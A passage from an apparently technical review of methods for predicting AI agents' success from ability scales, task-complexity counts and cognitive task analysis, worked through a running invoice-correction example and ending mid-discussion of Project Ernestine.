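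The supplement in *Nature* has more direct evidence. The scales predicted GPT-4o's results best, but this can't be mainly because GPT-4o rated the questions. It was still the most predictable model, with an AUC of 0.876, when DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, rated them instead. It was also the most predictable when the predictions came from the embeddings or the trained Llama model, neither of which used ratings.

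Zhou and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o failed more often on questions where its ratings differed from the human consensus. The correlation averaged −0.06 across the 18 scales, which they take to mean little or no association, but individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. With about 50 questions per scale, chance typically moves a correlation by 0.14. Five of the 18 correlations were at least twice that size, three in one direction and two in the other. This doesn't establish a bias, but the sample is too small to rule one out on individual scales.

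Changing the rating model also doesn't help if all language models share a weakness. When rating the invoice task, a model might overlook the stored records and give the task low levels for critical thinking. An agent built on a similar model might overlook the records too and fail, so the forecast would be too optimistic. Human ratings could expose this shared mistake, but the people who checked GPT-4o's ratings also wrote the study, and they rated exam questions.

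### Capabilities that employers take for granted

Prunty and colleagues developed their own scales to help companies decide which work to give to AI systems. They consider Fleishman's taxonomy the closest forerunner because it describes tasks by the abilities they require, but object that many of those abilities are physical. They also argue that lists of job skills focus on how adults differ from one another. An employer can assume an accountant understands that a file still exists after somebody closes the drawer, but can't assume such basic understanding in an AI system.

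Their list has 18 capabilities, the same number as ADeLe's demand scales but a different selection. It covers kinds of memory, control over one's own thinking and behaviour, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative capabilities. Each capability has a rubric with levels from 0 to 5. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated about 19,500 benchmark questions on all 18.

The two models' ratings were almost unrelated on two scales, with rank correlations of 0.09 or less, and the team dropped both scales. One covered attention and inhibitory control, and the other covered prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. Losing the prospective memory scale is a serious loss for describing agents' work, because an agent in the invoice task has to remember, after hours spent on the code, that it must still correct the records.

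On the 16 scales the team kept, the correlations between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. The team averaged the two ratings. If the lowest correlation is taken as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.55 for the average of two, which is still poor. On each of these scales, the two models' ratings were within one level of each other for at least 74% of the questions, but most levels were low, which makes such agreement easier.

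Demands on the 16 capabilities also tended to rise together, because hard questions are usually hard in several ways. If every question that needs a lot of planning also needs a lot of mental simulation, a model's failures can't show which of the two it lacks. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged capabilities whose demands rose together, which left eight:

- information integration and control
- language
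- semantic memory (knowledge of facts)
- episodic memory (memory of events)
- action planning and simulation
- instrumental reasoning (how actions and objects bring about results)
- social cognition
- object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight).

Merged capabilities may still be distinct. They overlap in the benchmark questions, and a better set of questions might separate them. An evaluator who rates existing agent tasks on many scales should expect the same difficulty, and would need to look for unusual tasks, such as long ones that need little reasoning.

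### Combining strengths and weaknesses

A profile lists abilities one by one, but a task usually needs several at once. Prunty and colleagues calculate a margin for each capability a question needs:

margin = capability − demand

They combine the margins into a single number z and add an intercept to it, which raises or lowers the chance of success on all questions. They then convert z into a chance of success, 1 / (1 + e^−z). Suppose the intercept is zero and a task needs reasoning and memory. An agent's reasoning is two points above the demand, and its memory is one point below.

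If strengths can make up for weaknesses, z is the average of the margins, (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5, and the chance of success is 62%. If the weakest capability determines the outcome, z is the smaller margin, −1, and the chance is 27%. The same profile and task therefore lead to very different forecasts depending on which assumption is used, and neither the profile nor the task specifies which one is right.

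Prunty and colleagues use a rule in between, called a soft minimum:

z = −(1/τ) · log(average of e^(−τ · margin))

The number τ sets how much the lowest margin counts. When τ is near zero, the rule is ordinary averaging, and when τ is very high, only the capability with the lowest margin matters. The paper uses τ = 1, which gives 41% in this example.

Averaging the margins can raise the predicted chance of success when a task gains a demand, which should only lower the chance or leave it unchanged. Suppose the task also needs a little language, for which the agent has a margin of five. The average margin rises from 0.5 to 2, and the predicted chance of success rises from 62% to 88%. The soft minimum has the same flaw to a lesser degree, with the chance rising from 41% to 51%. Under the weakest-link rule, the chance stays at 27%.

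The weakest-link rule suits the part of the invoice task where a single omission causes failure, since excellent reasoning about the code won't help an agent that forgets the records. The rule is too strict where an agent has another way to reach the same result. For example, an agent that can't keep track of excluded causes could repeat the relevant tests, which would take longer but need not cause failure.

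Real results have not settled the matter. Zhou and colleagues tried a similar approach, converting the difference between ability and demand on each scale into a probability and then combining the probabilities. The AUC averaged 0.741 with an ordinary mean, 0.738 with a geometric mean, which gives low values more influence, and 0.757 with a compromise between them. These differences are small, and all three results were well below the random forest's 0.839. But the questions were short, and long tasks with many parts that must all be right may favour a rule closer to taking the lowest probability.

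### What the recovery test shows

Prunty and colleagues used a simulation to help choose τ. They invented 20 agents with known capabilities, used their formula to generate each agent's successes and failures on the questions, and estimated the capabilities from these results alone. They then correlated the estimates with the true values for each of the eight capabilities.

With averaging, the correlations had a mean of 0.79 and a minimum of 0.61. With τ = 1, the mean was 0.84 and the minimum was 0.76. With τ = 2, the mean rose slightly to 0.85 but the minimum fell to 0.72, so the team chose τ = 1. They wanted a value that made capabilities easy to estimate, and did not base the choice on evidence that real models combine capabilities this way.

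The simulation also showed that agents' overall levels are hard to compare when each agent has its own intercept, because adding one point to all of an agent's capabilities and subtracting one from its intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. With separate intercepts, the team could recover each agent's relative strengths and weaknesses, but the correlation between estimated and true overall levels was only 0.12. Using one intercept for all agents raised it to 0.98.

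The test shows that the calculation works if the model behind it is true. It can't show whether the formula is true of real systems, because the same formula generated and analysed the results. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question to future work.

Six real systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, had similar profiles. Language, factual knowledge and social cognition were high, while planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence were low. The gap in factual knowledge between the best systems and the rest was small, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead in planning. These findings are plausible, but the three lowest capabilities were also the hardest to separate from others in the analysis. No question reached level 5 on any of the eight capabilities, and hardly any reached level 4, so the profiles provide little evidence of how the systems would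 cope with very demanding work.

### From capabilities to jobs

A company also has to find out which capabilities its work requires. In exercises run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), experts first judged directly whether AI could carry out occupational tasks, and later rated AI on the capabilities those tasks require. Breaking a task into capabilities can show why the experts expect AI to fail at it. But they still have to judge what AI can do, and Prunty and colleagues consider such forecasts unreliable and quickly outdated. They prefer to measure AI systems with benchmarks and ask workers only about their work, which they know well and which changes more slowly.

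The researchers surveyed employees in six fields, from warehousing to programming, and kept 410 responses. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job, then chose the five capabilities that mattered most for each activity and divided 100 points among those capabilities. People recruited through companies and people recruited online gave similar average scores, with a correlation of 0.80 when the researchers compared activities. Planning, language, and memory for facts and procedures were important almost everywhere.

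The team combined these points with the AI systems' profiles to score each system's suitability for 18 activities. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18, and the order of the other systems changed little. Prunty and colleagues explain that nearly every activity puts weight on the same core capabilities. The profiles therefore added little to an overall ranking as a guide to choosing a system. The exceptions were mostly social activities, such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini moved up among the weaker systems.

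One reason may be that the employees rated how important each capability was to a task, not how much of it the task required. Reasoning might deserve 40 of the 100 points both for the invoice task and for correcting an obvious error in a single line of code. Both tasks would then get the same suitability score, although the invoice task is far harder. Employees may also overlook capabilities they use without noticing, such as keeping track of objects, and these are among the capabilities AI systems seem to lack.

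The suitability score is also a weighted average, so a strength can hide a weakness that would make the system fail. Prunty and colleagues varied this assumption and found that most rankings stayed the same. However, they did not compare the scores with how well any of the systems did the work, so the rankings could still be wrong. They describe the scores as a way to choose which systems to try out, not as chances of success. They profiled models without the scaffolds that can supply some missing capabilities.

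## Task characteristics and models of task complexity

Ability scales don't capture the permanent correction or the hidden tests in the invoice task because both are task characteristics. Researchers have rated and counted such characteristics, and the results cover some of what ability scales leave out. However, the early correlations with human performance are weaker evidence than they appear, and the counts depend heavily on how an analyst divides up the work.

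### Nineteen scales for the task itself

Farina and Wheaton wrote 19 seven-point scales for the five parts of a task in the AIR team's definition, such as the goal and the procedures. Each scale has a definition and a few examples. The examples for the number of procedural steps are pressing a button when a light comes on at the low end, then typing a business letter, and building a radio from a kit at the high end. Other scales cover how many units of output the performer must produce, how precise the responses must be, and how much each step depends on the one before. The decision-making scale is based on the share of steps at which the performer must choose what to do next. More than 75% is high, as in diagnosing an illness, and less than 25% is low, as in reciting a verse from memory.

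The invoice task would score about 6 for procedural steps and 6 or 7 for decision making. It would score 1 on a revised scale for feedback speed, because the agent never learns whether it passed. If the evaluator let the agent run the tests, that score would rise to 6 or 7, a change that Fleishman's ability scales can't represent. But no scale measures whether the performer can undo a mistake, and several measure things that hardly matter to an agent at a terminal, such as muscular effort.

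To test the scales, three research assistants rated 37 simple laboratory tasks, nearly all of them tests of movement. Seven of the 19 scales had a reliability of at least 0.70 for the mean of the three raters, which corresponds to about 0.44 for one rater. One scale that fell below 0.70 measured how strictly the performer must follow the procedures. The raters agreed closely on it, but its intraclass correlation was low because they gave the tasks such similar scores. The same would happen if raters scored METR's tasks on whether a program can grade them, since the answer is nearly always yes.

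In another trial, 28 students rated 20 tasks on 16 revised scales. A single student's ratings would have been fairly reliable on only one scale. The students largely failed to give reliable ratings to the five mental tasks, which were done with pencil and paper. Farina and Wheaton left these tasks out of the analysis and limited the scales, for the time being, to tests of movement. This makes the scales less useful for evaluating AI agents, because the excluded tasks are the ones most like an agent's work.

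In the last trial, two judges who knew the scales well rated 21 tracking tasks, in which a person tries to keep a pointer on a moving target. Only four of the 18 scales reached 0.70 for the mean of the two judges, but on eight scales the judges were within one point of each other at least 90% of the time.

Three scales were among the six most reliable both for the research assistants and for these two judges: the number of output units, the number of procedural steps, and the number of hands, feet or other body parts that must act at once. All three are nearly counts, and Farina and Wheaton recommended that later versions rely more on counts and less on ratings.

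### What the ratings predicted

The researchers then checked whether the ratings could account for results that other people had already published. For 26 of the 37 laboratory tasks, they could express performance as units completed per second, the same measure that Theologus and Fleishman used to validate the ability scales. They entered the six most reliable scales into a regression and kept four:

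units per second = −1.06 + 1.25 × (stimulus duration) − 0.20 × (output units) − 1.07 × (time each unit must be maintained) − 0.09 × (simultaneity of responses)

The multiple correlation was 0.85, or 0.82 after a correction for the small sample, so the ratings seemed to account for about 67% of the variation in performance.

Most of the equation's fit comes from two tasks. Stimulus duration, the strongest predictor, was rated 7 for two tapping tests and 4 for the other 24 tasks. People managed about 5.1 taps per second on the tapping tests and averaged 1.4 units per second on everything else. This difference alone produces a correlation of 0.78. The scale for how long a unit must be maintained separates one task, a balancing test, from the other 25, and the equation predicts that test's result almost perfectly because the scale's weight could be set to fit that single case. More than half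 of the tasks shared the same ratings on all four scales, so the equation predicts 1.38 units per second for each of them, while the real figures ranged from 0.38 to 2.49.

A second regression used 20 of the tracking tasks and predicted the percentage of time people stayed on target after five minutes of practice. It kept four scales: procedural steps, precision of responses, number of responses and output units. The corrected correlation was 0.73, which means the scales explained 53% of the variation. Each additional point for procedural steps lowered the prediction by 19 percentage points, which is the expected direction.

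The positive weight for the number of responses is harder to believe, since people did worse on tasks that needed more responses. The weight is probably positive because tasks with more responses nearly always had more steps too (the two ratings correlated at 0.90), and a regression on 20 tasks can't separate the effects of two features that rise together. Farina and Wheaton hoped that equipment designers would use such weights to decide which feature of a task to change, but a designer who followed this equation would add responses to try to make a task easier.

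They had too few tasks to test either equation on new ones, and they said that convincing proof would require such a test.

Their report also proposes sorting old experiments by whether people learned better with practice massed together or spread out, then checking whether the tasks in each group had different profiles. Evaluators could use nearly the same method to compare two scaffolds, by collecting the tasks on which each one did better and looking for characteristics that distinguish the two groups. Someone with a new task could then use the task's profile to choose a scaffold.

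### Counting acts, cues and dependencies

In *Task complexity*, Wood (1986) measured complexity by counting features of a task instead of rating them. He defined it as the number of a task's parts, the relations among them, and how much these change during the work. His model describes a task by its products, the acts required to make them, and the information cues the performer must take into account during each act.

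Component complexity is the total number of cues over all distinct acts:

TC₁ = Σⱼ Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ

Here Wᵢⱼ is the number of cues for act i in subtask j. Coordinative complexity counts the precedence relations, where rᵢ is the number of such relations for act i:

TC₂ = Σᵢ rᵢ

Dynamic complexity adds up how much both totals change from one period f to the next:

TC₃ = Σ_f ( |TC₁(f+1) − TC₁(f)| + |TC₂(f+1) − TC₂(f)| )

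The table divides the invoice task into eight acts and treats it as a single subtask. For each act, the last column lists only the acts that must come immediately before it, so that each relation counts once.

| Act | Information cues | Number of cues | Must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Read the complaint | size of the error, invoices mentioned | 2 | – |
| B. Find the wrong invoices | line items, tax rates, stored totals | 3 | A |
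| C. Locate the rounding code | structure of the repository, calls to rounding functions | 2 | A |
| D. Identify the faulty rule | wrong invoices, rule in the code, correct rule | 3 | B, C |
| E. Change the code | faulty lines, correct rule | 2 | D |
| F. Test the repair on a copy | recalculated totals, expected totals | 2 | E |
| G. Choose the records to correct | stored totals, recalculated totals | 2 | F |
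| H. Correct the records | list of records, new totals | 2 | G |

Component complexity is therefore 18 and coordinative complexity is 8. Dynamic complexity is 0, because nothing changes unless the agent changes it. If the company began refunding customers halfway through, the agent would need another act to exclude refunded invoices. This act might have three cues, and it might have to follow one act and precede another. Component complexity would then rise to 21 and coordinative complexity to 10, and dynamic complexity would be 3 + 2 = 5.

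These totals describe the work in more detail than "four hours" does. A four-hour job with 40 short, independent acts would have a higher component complexity and a much lower coordinative complexity. But the model doesn't measure what makes the invoice task risky. The totals would still be 18, 8 and 0 if the agent could restore the original records with one command. Showing the agent the tests would make success more likely, but the model would rate the task as more complex. It would add an act, with perhaps two cues and two precedence relations, which would raise the component and coordinative totals to 20 and 10.

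Wood counts distinct acts, so correcting 400 records in the same way is one act. That is reasonable for an agent that writes a script to do it. But an agent that edits the records one by one, and gets each right 99.9% of the time, has only a 67% chance of getting all 400 right, and the count does not reflect this risk.

Researchers have cited the model far more often than they have used it in full. Goh and Pentland (2018), in *Towards a dynamic theory of enacted complexity*, report that a review of more than 700 studies citing either Wood or his successor Donald Campbell found only one that measured all three of Wood's dimensions, a 1998 study of software maintenance by Banker, Davis and Slaughter. Most researchers count only the required acts, which is convenient. For the invoice task, this count is 8, which doesn't show which acts depend on which.

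### Paths, end states and uncertainty

Campbell (1988) looked for the sources of complexity in the relation between what a performer can do and what they want to achieve. He identified four:

- several possible paths to the goal
- several end states that the performer has to reach
- conflict among them, so that progress towards one gets in the way of another
- uncertain links between an action and its result.

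The invoice task has at least three of these. The fault could be in many places, so there are many lines of investigation. The agent has to reach two end states, correct code and correct records. It can't be sure that a plausible repair will pass the hidden tests. There is little conflict, though there would be more if the company also wanted the fix within ten minutes. In Campbell's typology, a task with both several paths and several end states is a "fuzzy task".

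A large number of paths can make a task harder or easier, so counting them is not enough to measure difficulty. If a fault could plausibly be in any of 20 places and only one is right, the agent has a lot of searching to do, but if 20 different repairs would all work, it will almost certainly find one that works. An analyst therefore has to know how many of the paths succeed, and finding this out for a new task often requires solving it first.

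Later writers kept adding sources. Liu and Li (2012) found 24 distinct definitions of task complexity and condensed the field into ten dimensions:

| Dimension | Meaning | Invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Size | how many parts there are | 8 acts and 18 cues |
| Variety | how many kinds of parts | a complaint, code and records |
| Ambiguity | how unclear or incomplete the parts are | the complaint doesn't mention the tests |
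| Relationship | how far the parts depend on each other | correct records depend on correct code |
| Variability | how far the parts change | nothing changes by itself |
| Unreliability | how much information is wrong or misleading | comments in the code may be out of date |
| Novelty | how unusual the events are | a common fault in an unfamiliar repository |
| Incongruity | how far the parts clash | line items don't add up to the stored totals |
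| Action complexity | how demanding the actions are | a lot of deduction, no movement |
| Temporal demand | time pressure and simultaneous work | little |

This covers more than Wood's three indexes, and several rows resemble METR's messiness factors, such as a changing environment or missing information about the scoring. However, most of the dimensions are ratings again, so two analysts can't settle a disagreement about ambiguity by comparing lists, as they could for the number of acts. None of the ten dimensions covers whether a mistake is permanent.

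### Complexity, difficulty and the performer

A task can be difficult without being complex. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, give the example of learning the symbols of the periodic table. This takes a long time because there are so many symbols, but a student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine. Solving 3x = 9 is a much smaller task, but to understand the steps, a beginner has to keep in mind all the symbols in the problem and its solution at once, 15 by the paper's count.

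Chen and colleagues, who study teaching, define complexity as the number of elements that a person must process at the same time, which they call element interactivity. It depends on the person as well as the material, because someone who knows algebra recognises an equation as a familiar whole and has almost nothing to keep in mind. Of the 24 definitions that Liu and Li collected, only two include the performer's prior knowledge.

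Wood's count measures objective complexity, which stays the same whoever does the task. Element interactivity is closer to experienced complexity. The two can differ greatly. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to make the same repairs, yet Wood's formulas would give each issue one score for both groups. The maintainers already knew where the relevant code was and how its parts fitted together, so they may have recalled as a single fact what the contractors had to search for.

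The complexity of a task also depends on the method a person uses. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Ngu and colleagues on two ways of teaching algebra. Students who learned to move a term to the other side of an equation and reverse its sign had less trouble than students who learned to perform the same operation on both sides. The equations were the same, but the second method requires students to handle more elements. Writing things down reduces the number of elements a person has to remember at once.

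Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, also define complexity by the number of cues someone must process, and they place it in a three-dimensional space of person, task and situation. This fits agents quite well, with the scaffold as part of the situation. For the same invoice task, a scaffold that prints all 400 wrong invoices gives the agent far more to process than one that prints "400 totals are one cent too low".

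Comparing tasks across many agents requires a measure of objective complexity, because a task's complexity score must not change with every model. Experienced complexity is more suitable for forecasting one agent's results. But the usual measures of it rely on what a teacher knows about a student, or on knowledge tests, and nobody can directly observe what a language model treats as a single familiar element.

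### Step counts and the success of AI systems

The simplest reason to expect a step count to predict success is that every step is a chance to fail. If an agent completes each act correctly with probability p, the acts are independent and no mistake can be repaired, then

P(success) = pⁿ

for a task with n acts. An agent with p = 0.95 would finish the eight acts of the invoice task 66% of the time, and a task with 16 such acts 44% of the time.

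Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, applied this idea to METR's results, replacing the number of acts with human time. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work, its success rate halves each time the task's length increases by the agent's 50% horizon. Its 50% horizon should then be 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long. The model is roughly right but too simple, likely in part because tasks of the same length are not equally risky. A mixture of safe and risky tasks produces failures even among short tasks, which lowers the 80% horizon. On Ord's model, an 80% chance of success on the invoice task would require a 50% horizon of about 12 hours instead of 20.

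The steps in a task aren't independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) isolated the effect of task length by giving language models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, telling them at every turn which words to look up, and asking them to keep a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew, and models were more likely to make a mistake when the record of their work already contained mistakes. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have the second problem. So how well the number of steps predicts performance can change from one generation of models to the next.

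When tasks differ, the kind of step affects difficulty more than the number of steps. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave language models puzzles whose length they could set exactly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes 11. A step count would have ranked the river crossing as easier. The researchers suspected that river-crossing puzzles of that size were rare in the model's training data.

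Neither experiment involved agents with tools, and both used models that are now old. The evidence on structure for agents is mostly indirect. Ge and colleagues included scales for the size of a solution and how much of the codebase it affects, but tested them as part of a larger set. Rein reported that METR's attempt to count the actions in a task gave few insights.

Even a count that predicts success well may not improve on predictions based on human time, because tasks with more steps usually take people longer. Comparing tasks that take equally long but have different structures is more informative. In a chain such as the invoice task, a wrong rule at act D spoils every later act, whereas a mistake in one of 40 unrelated repairs affects only that repair. An evaluator who requires all 40 repairs to be right would still record a failure.

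Opportunities to check the work can also matter more than a difference in task length. If the agent in the example above catches and repairs half of its mistakes, its chance of getting through an act rises from 95% to 97.5%, and its chance of finishing the invoice task rises from 66% to 82%. It could then complete 16 acts about as reliably as it completed eight before. A useful structural description would therefore record where the agent can detect a mistake as well as how many acts there are. In the invoice task, the agent can detect a mistake after act F but not after act H, when the records have already changed.

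### How finely to divide the work

Wood's formulas do not define the size of an act. One analyst might list only three acts for the invoice task: find the fault (using the complaint, the stored totals and the code), repair and test the code (using the correct rule and the expected totals), and correct the records (using the old and new totals). The task then has a component complexity of 7 and a coordinative complexity of 2, compared with 18 and 8 before. Another analyst might list every terminal command as a separate act and reach several hundred.

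Analysts can also disagree about what counts as a precedence relation. The table above counts only immediate predecessors. An analyst who also counts indirect ones, on the grounds that the agent must read the complaint before correcting the records, gets 27 relations from the same eight acts.

Counts of acts are hard to compare across tasks when an analyst breaks some tasks down in more detail than others. An analyst who knows databases well may write "correct the records" as one act but divide an unfamiliar statistical job into ten, so the count reflects the analyst's knowledge as much as the task. Consistent differences between analysts are less of a problem. If one analyst always listed three times as many acts as another, they would rank the tasks identically, and a regression could correct for the difference.

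*Quantifying the Contribution of Task Complexity Factors*, a chapter on tasks that follow written procedures, sets out eight phases for measuring a task's complexity. The analyst extracts the structure of the procedure, lists the required actions in order, picks out the distinctive ones, and identifies the information that each requires. The analyst then assigns each distinctive action a level of domain knowledge and a level of engineering decision, draws four kinds of graph, and calculates the complexity from them. This approach suits the control of large, safety-critical systems, because the operators have a written procedure that the analyst can start from.

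The invoice task has no such text. The analyst must work out how an agent would do the job before counting the acts, so two analysts can disagree about the method as well as the acts. The nearest evidence on agreement comes from the scale Farina and Wheaton used for procedural steps, which was reliable when three raters' scores were averaged. But their raters had two-page descriptions of simple apparatus, including the instructions given to the person being tested, and only had to pick a number from 1 to 7.

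The agent may also take a route the analyst didn't foresee. It could skip the search for the fault and write a script that recalculates every invoice under each common rounding rule. It would then pick the rule that gives the right totals, put it into the code and overwrite the wrong records. Together with reading the complaint, that makes five acts with about two cues each, or a component complexity of 10. The acts form a chain with four precedence relations. By these counts, the task is about half as complex as it was for an agent that reads the code. Neither figure is wrong, because Wood's model counts the acts that a task requires, and few specific acts are essential to this task.

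### Counting the routes that performers take

Hærem, Pentland and Miller (2015) avoid this problem by building the description from what performers actually do. They model a task as a network in which each node is an act by a particular actor, and an arrow connects two acts if one follows the other. Their index of complexity is the number of paths through the network. Unlike Wood's sums, it can grow exponentially as the analyst adds acts and arrows.

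Including the actor greatly increases the number of paths when several actors share the work. If a single agent always performs the eight acts of the invoice task in the same order, there is one path. If either of two agents may do each act, still in that order, there are 2⁸ = 256. Some scaffolds divide work among several agents, and for these the index would capture the extra coordination that Wood's formulas ignore, but not the benefit of having a second agent check the first one's repair.

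Goh and Pentland applied the measure to a 15-month video game project, using the team's daily schedules. They sorted 2,428 pieces of work into six kinds of action and four roles, such as art and programming, and drew a network for each three-week phase. Their index is logarithmic, so each additional point means ten times as many paths. It ranged from 1.56 in one phase to 5.80 in another, a roughly 17,000-fold difference in the number of paths.

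Task complexity rose when the designers kept revising the game, because artists and programmers had to redo their work. It fell from 5.80 to 3.16 when a deadline approached and the team postponed features. Postponing some of them made the game worse, which led to more redesign later. A list of required acts drawn up at the start would not have predicted these changes.

However, the choice of categories matters here as much as it does in Wood's model. Goh and Pentland began with 12 kinds of action and merged them into six, which halved the number of possible nodes from 48 to 24. The length of the observation matters too. The index for the whole project was 18.1, which corresponds to about two trillion times as many paths as in the most complex single phase. Combining the phases connects acts that happened months apart, so most of those paths are sequences that nobody followed.

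For example, suppose one agent finds the wrong invoices and then locates the rounding code, while another does the same two acts in reverse order. A network drawn from both logs contains four routes from reading the complaint to identifying the faulty rule. Two of those routes skip one of the acts, even though both agents performed both.

Agents are easy to analyse this way because a scaffold can log every command with almost no overhead. *The effect of repertoire, routinization and enacted complexity* describes two further measures that an evaluator could compute from such logs: the number of recognisable patterns in the work and the fraction of actions that fit them. The study uses the size of the repertoire, among other things, to predict how well people perform a task.

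But a network drawn from logs describes behaviour, so it has the weakness that Hackman pointed out. An agent that is lost in the repository will try many things in many orders, and the evaluator will record a complex task. The high path count may then correlate with failure because the agent's confusion caused both. The evaluator also has no logs for a new task, though older agents' logs could help forecast the results of a newer agent that works in a similar way.

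## Cognitive task analysis

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for learning what skilled people notice, know and decide during a task. Analysts observe and interview these people or build models of their work. In the invoice task, this could show how a skilled person decides which records are safe to change, which a count of acts doesn't show. The usual product is a diagram, a list of cues or a predicted time. The methods have a strong record in training people and a less consistent one in predicting how well people will perform. For agents, they may be most useful for checking what a benchmark task really tests and for working out why a run failed.

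### Hierarchical task analysis

John Annett, Keith Duncan and their colleagues developed hierarchical task analysis in the 1960s to plan training for operators in steel and petrochemical plants. Older methods listed a worker's movements, which revealed little once automation had turned much of the work into monitoring and deciding. Annett explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003) that the newer method starts from goals because people can reach the same goal by different routes.

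The analyst divides the overall goal into subgoals, and those into smaller ones. Each unit, called an operation, has a goal, an input (the circumstances that make the goal active), an action, and feedback that shows whether the performer has reached the goal. A plan specifies whether the performer carries out the operations in a fixed sequence, chooses among them according to circumstances, or does several at once.

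An analyst could keep dividing a task forever, so Annett and Duncan's rule is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by its cost, p × c, is acceptably low. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the first change to the invoice code is wrong, and redoing it takes ten minutes. The expected loss is two minutes, so the analyst can stop there. If there is a 5% chance of changing the wrong records, and sorting out the accounts would take 50 hours, the expected loss is two and a half hours. The analyst should examine that operation more closely, even though it is less likely to go wrong. Wood's act counts have no such rule. However, analysts often estimate p and c themselves, so two analysts may still stop at different levels.

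A short analysis of the invoice task could look like this:

| Operation | Input | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the faulty rule | the complaint | one rule explains every wrong invoice |
| 2. Repair the code | the faulty rule | on a copy, only the wrong totals change |
| 3. Correct the stored records | a repair that works on the copy | every stored total matches the recalculated one |
| 3.1 Choose the records to change | a list of totals that differ | the same fault explains every record on the list |
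| 3.2 Rehearse the correction on a copy | the final list | the number of records changed equals the number on the list |
| 3.3 Correct the real records | a successful rehearsal | a new comparison finds no differences, but any mistake is already permanent |

The overall plan is to do 1, 2 and 3 in order and go back to 1 if any wrong invoice remains unexplained. Operations 1 and 2 need no further detail here because mistakes in them are cheap to repair. Operation 3.1 does, so the analyst asks an expert what would make them hesitate before touching the records. Plausible answers include:

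| Cue | Why an expert would hesitate |
|---|---|
| Some totals are wrong by more than a cent | there may be a second fault |
| Some wrong invoices are older than the faulty code | something else must have caused those errors |
| A customer has already paid the wrong amount | the corrected total would no longer match the payment |
| Far more records differ than the complaint suggests | the new rule may be the wrong one |
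| Another table stores the same totals | correcting only one table would leave the two in conflict |

Ability scales would reduce this list to a high score for problem sensitivity or critical thinking. The list itself is more useful to someone teaching the task or to an evaluator who wants to know what an agent overlooked.

However, two analysts may produce quite different lists. Annett concedes that there is little direct evidence on the method's reliability and validity. In one study he describes, students who had learned the method analysed how to paint a door or make a cup of tea. They did badly, especially at arranging the operations in a hierarchy. Students with better training produced better analyses, but these still had problems. In another study, nine engineering students tried 11 methods on a car radio and cassette player, and hierarchical task analysis took the longest. Professionals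 also take shortcuts. In a survey of the defence industry, only half of the studies specified a stopping rule.

One comparison of ergonomics methods checked analysts' predictions against people's behaviour. Hierarchical task analysis had a reliability of 0.23, and its predictions correlated at only 0.19 with what people did. Simple checklists did slightly better, with 0.31 and 0.21. The comparison is a little unfair, because hierarchical task analysis shows where to look for failures but doesn't list the kinds of failure to expect. Annett suggests that its continued use over 30 years may be the best evidence of its value. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, calls it a core method in ergonomics. Both judge the method by Miller's standard, the number of people who use it, which is little evidence that its analyses are right.

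### The critical decision method

Asking experts to describe their work isn't enough to identify the cues in the second table. Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck, and compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps compiled from detailed interviews with experts. On average, the surgeons left out 71% of the steps that involved clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. The usual explanation is that practice makes these steps automatic, so experts no longer notice them.

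The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s to recover such steps. An expert retells one difficult incident several times, in an interview that typically takes about two hours. For the invoice task, the expert might recall a time when something nearly went wrong while they were correcting financial records.

1. The expert tells the whole story without interruption.
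2. The interviewer and the expert put the events on a timeline and mark each point where the expert made a decision or began to see the situation differently.
3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they were trying to achieve, what the situation reminded them of and what else they could have done.
4. The interviewer changes the story. What if the customers had already paid? What would a beginner have missed?

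Klein's team first used such interviews with fire commanders, who said they rarely compared options. They usually recognised a type of fire and did what had worked before. A description that listed only the available choices would omit the most important information, the signs that made one choice seem obvious.

In Sullivan and colleagues' study, the surgeons described 44% of the steps in an interview before any prompting and 66% after it. A single expert left out about a third of the steps even after prompting, so an analyst needs to interview several. Some of the omitted steps may have been ones that a good surgeon can skip, since the full list combined what different experts had said.

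The method also depends on memory. An expert who knows how the incident ended may remember noticing a warning sign that they only understood later. Experts tend to choose dramatic incidents, too. An evaluator who asked ten engineers about their worst database corrections would learn a lot about rare disasters but might hear little about ordinary mistakes.

### GOMS and Project Ernestine

GOMS models describe routine computer work in enough detail to predict how long it takes. The name stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules. Operators are elementary actions such as pressing a key or reading a word, and a method is a sequence of operators that achieves a goal. Selection rules are used to choose between methods that achieve the same goal. For example, an engineer correcting 400 invoice records could edit each one or write a script, and might follow the rule "use a script for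 more than ten records".

*A Guide to GOMS Model Usability* describes the simplest version of GOMS, which adds up the times of the elementary actions. This gives the wrong total when a person does several things at once. A more complex version, CPM-GOMS, uses a network showing which actions must wait for others. The predicted time is the length of the critical path, the slowest chain of actions through the network. If a customer talks for four seconds while an operator presses two keys, removing both keystrokes saves no time.

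*Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) tested this version at NYNEX, an American telephone company that was considering new workstations for its operators. The new workstation needed fewer keystrokes for most calls and displayed a full screen faster. A simple calculation from these savings predicted that calls would be 18.6% shorter, saving about $12.2 million a year.

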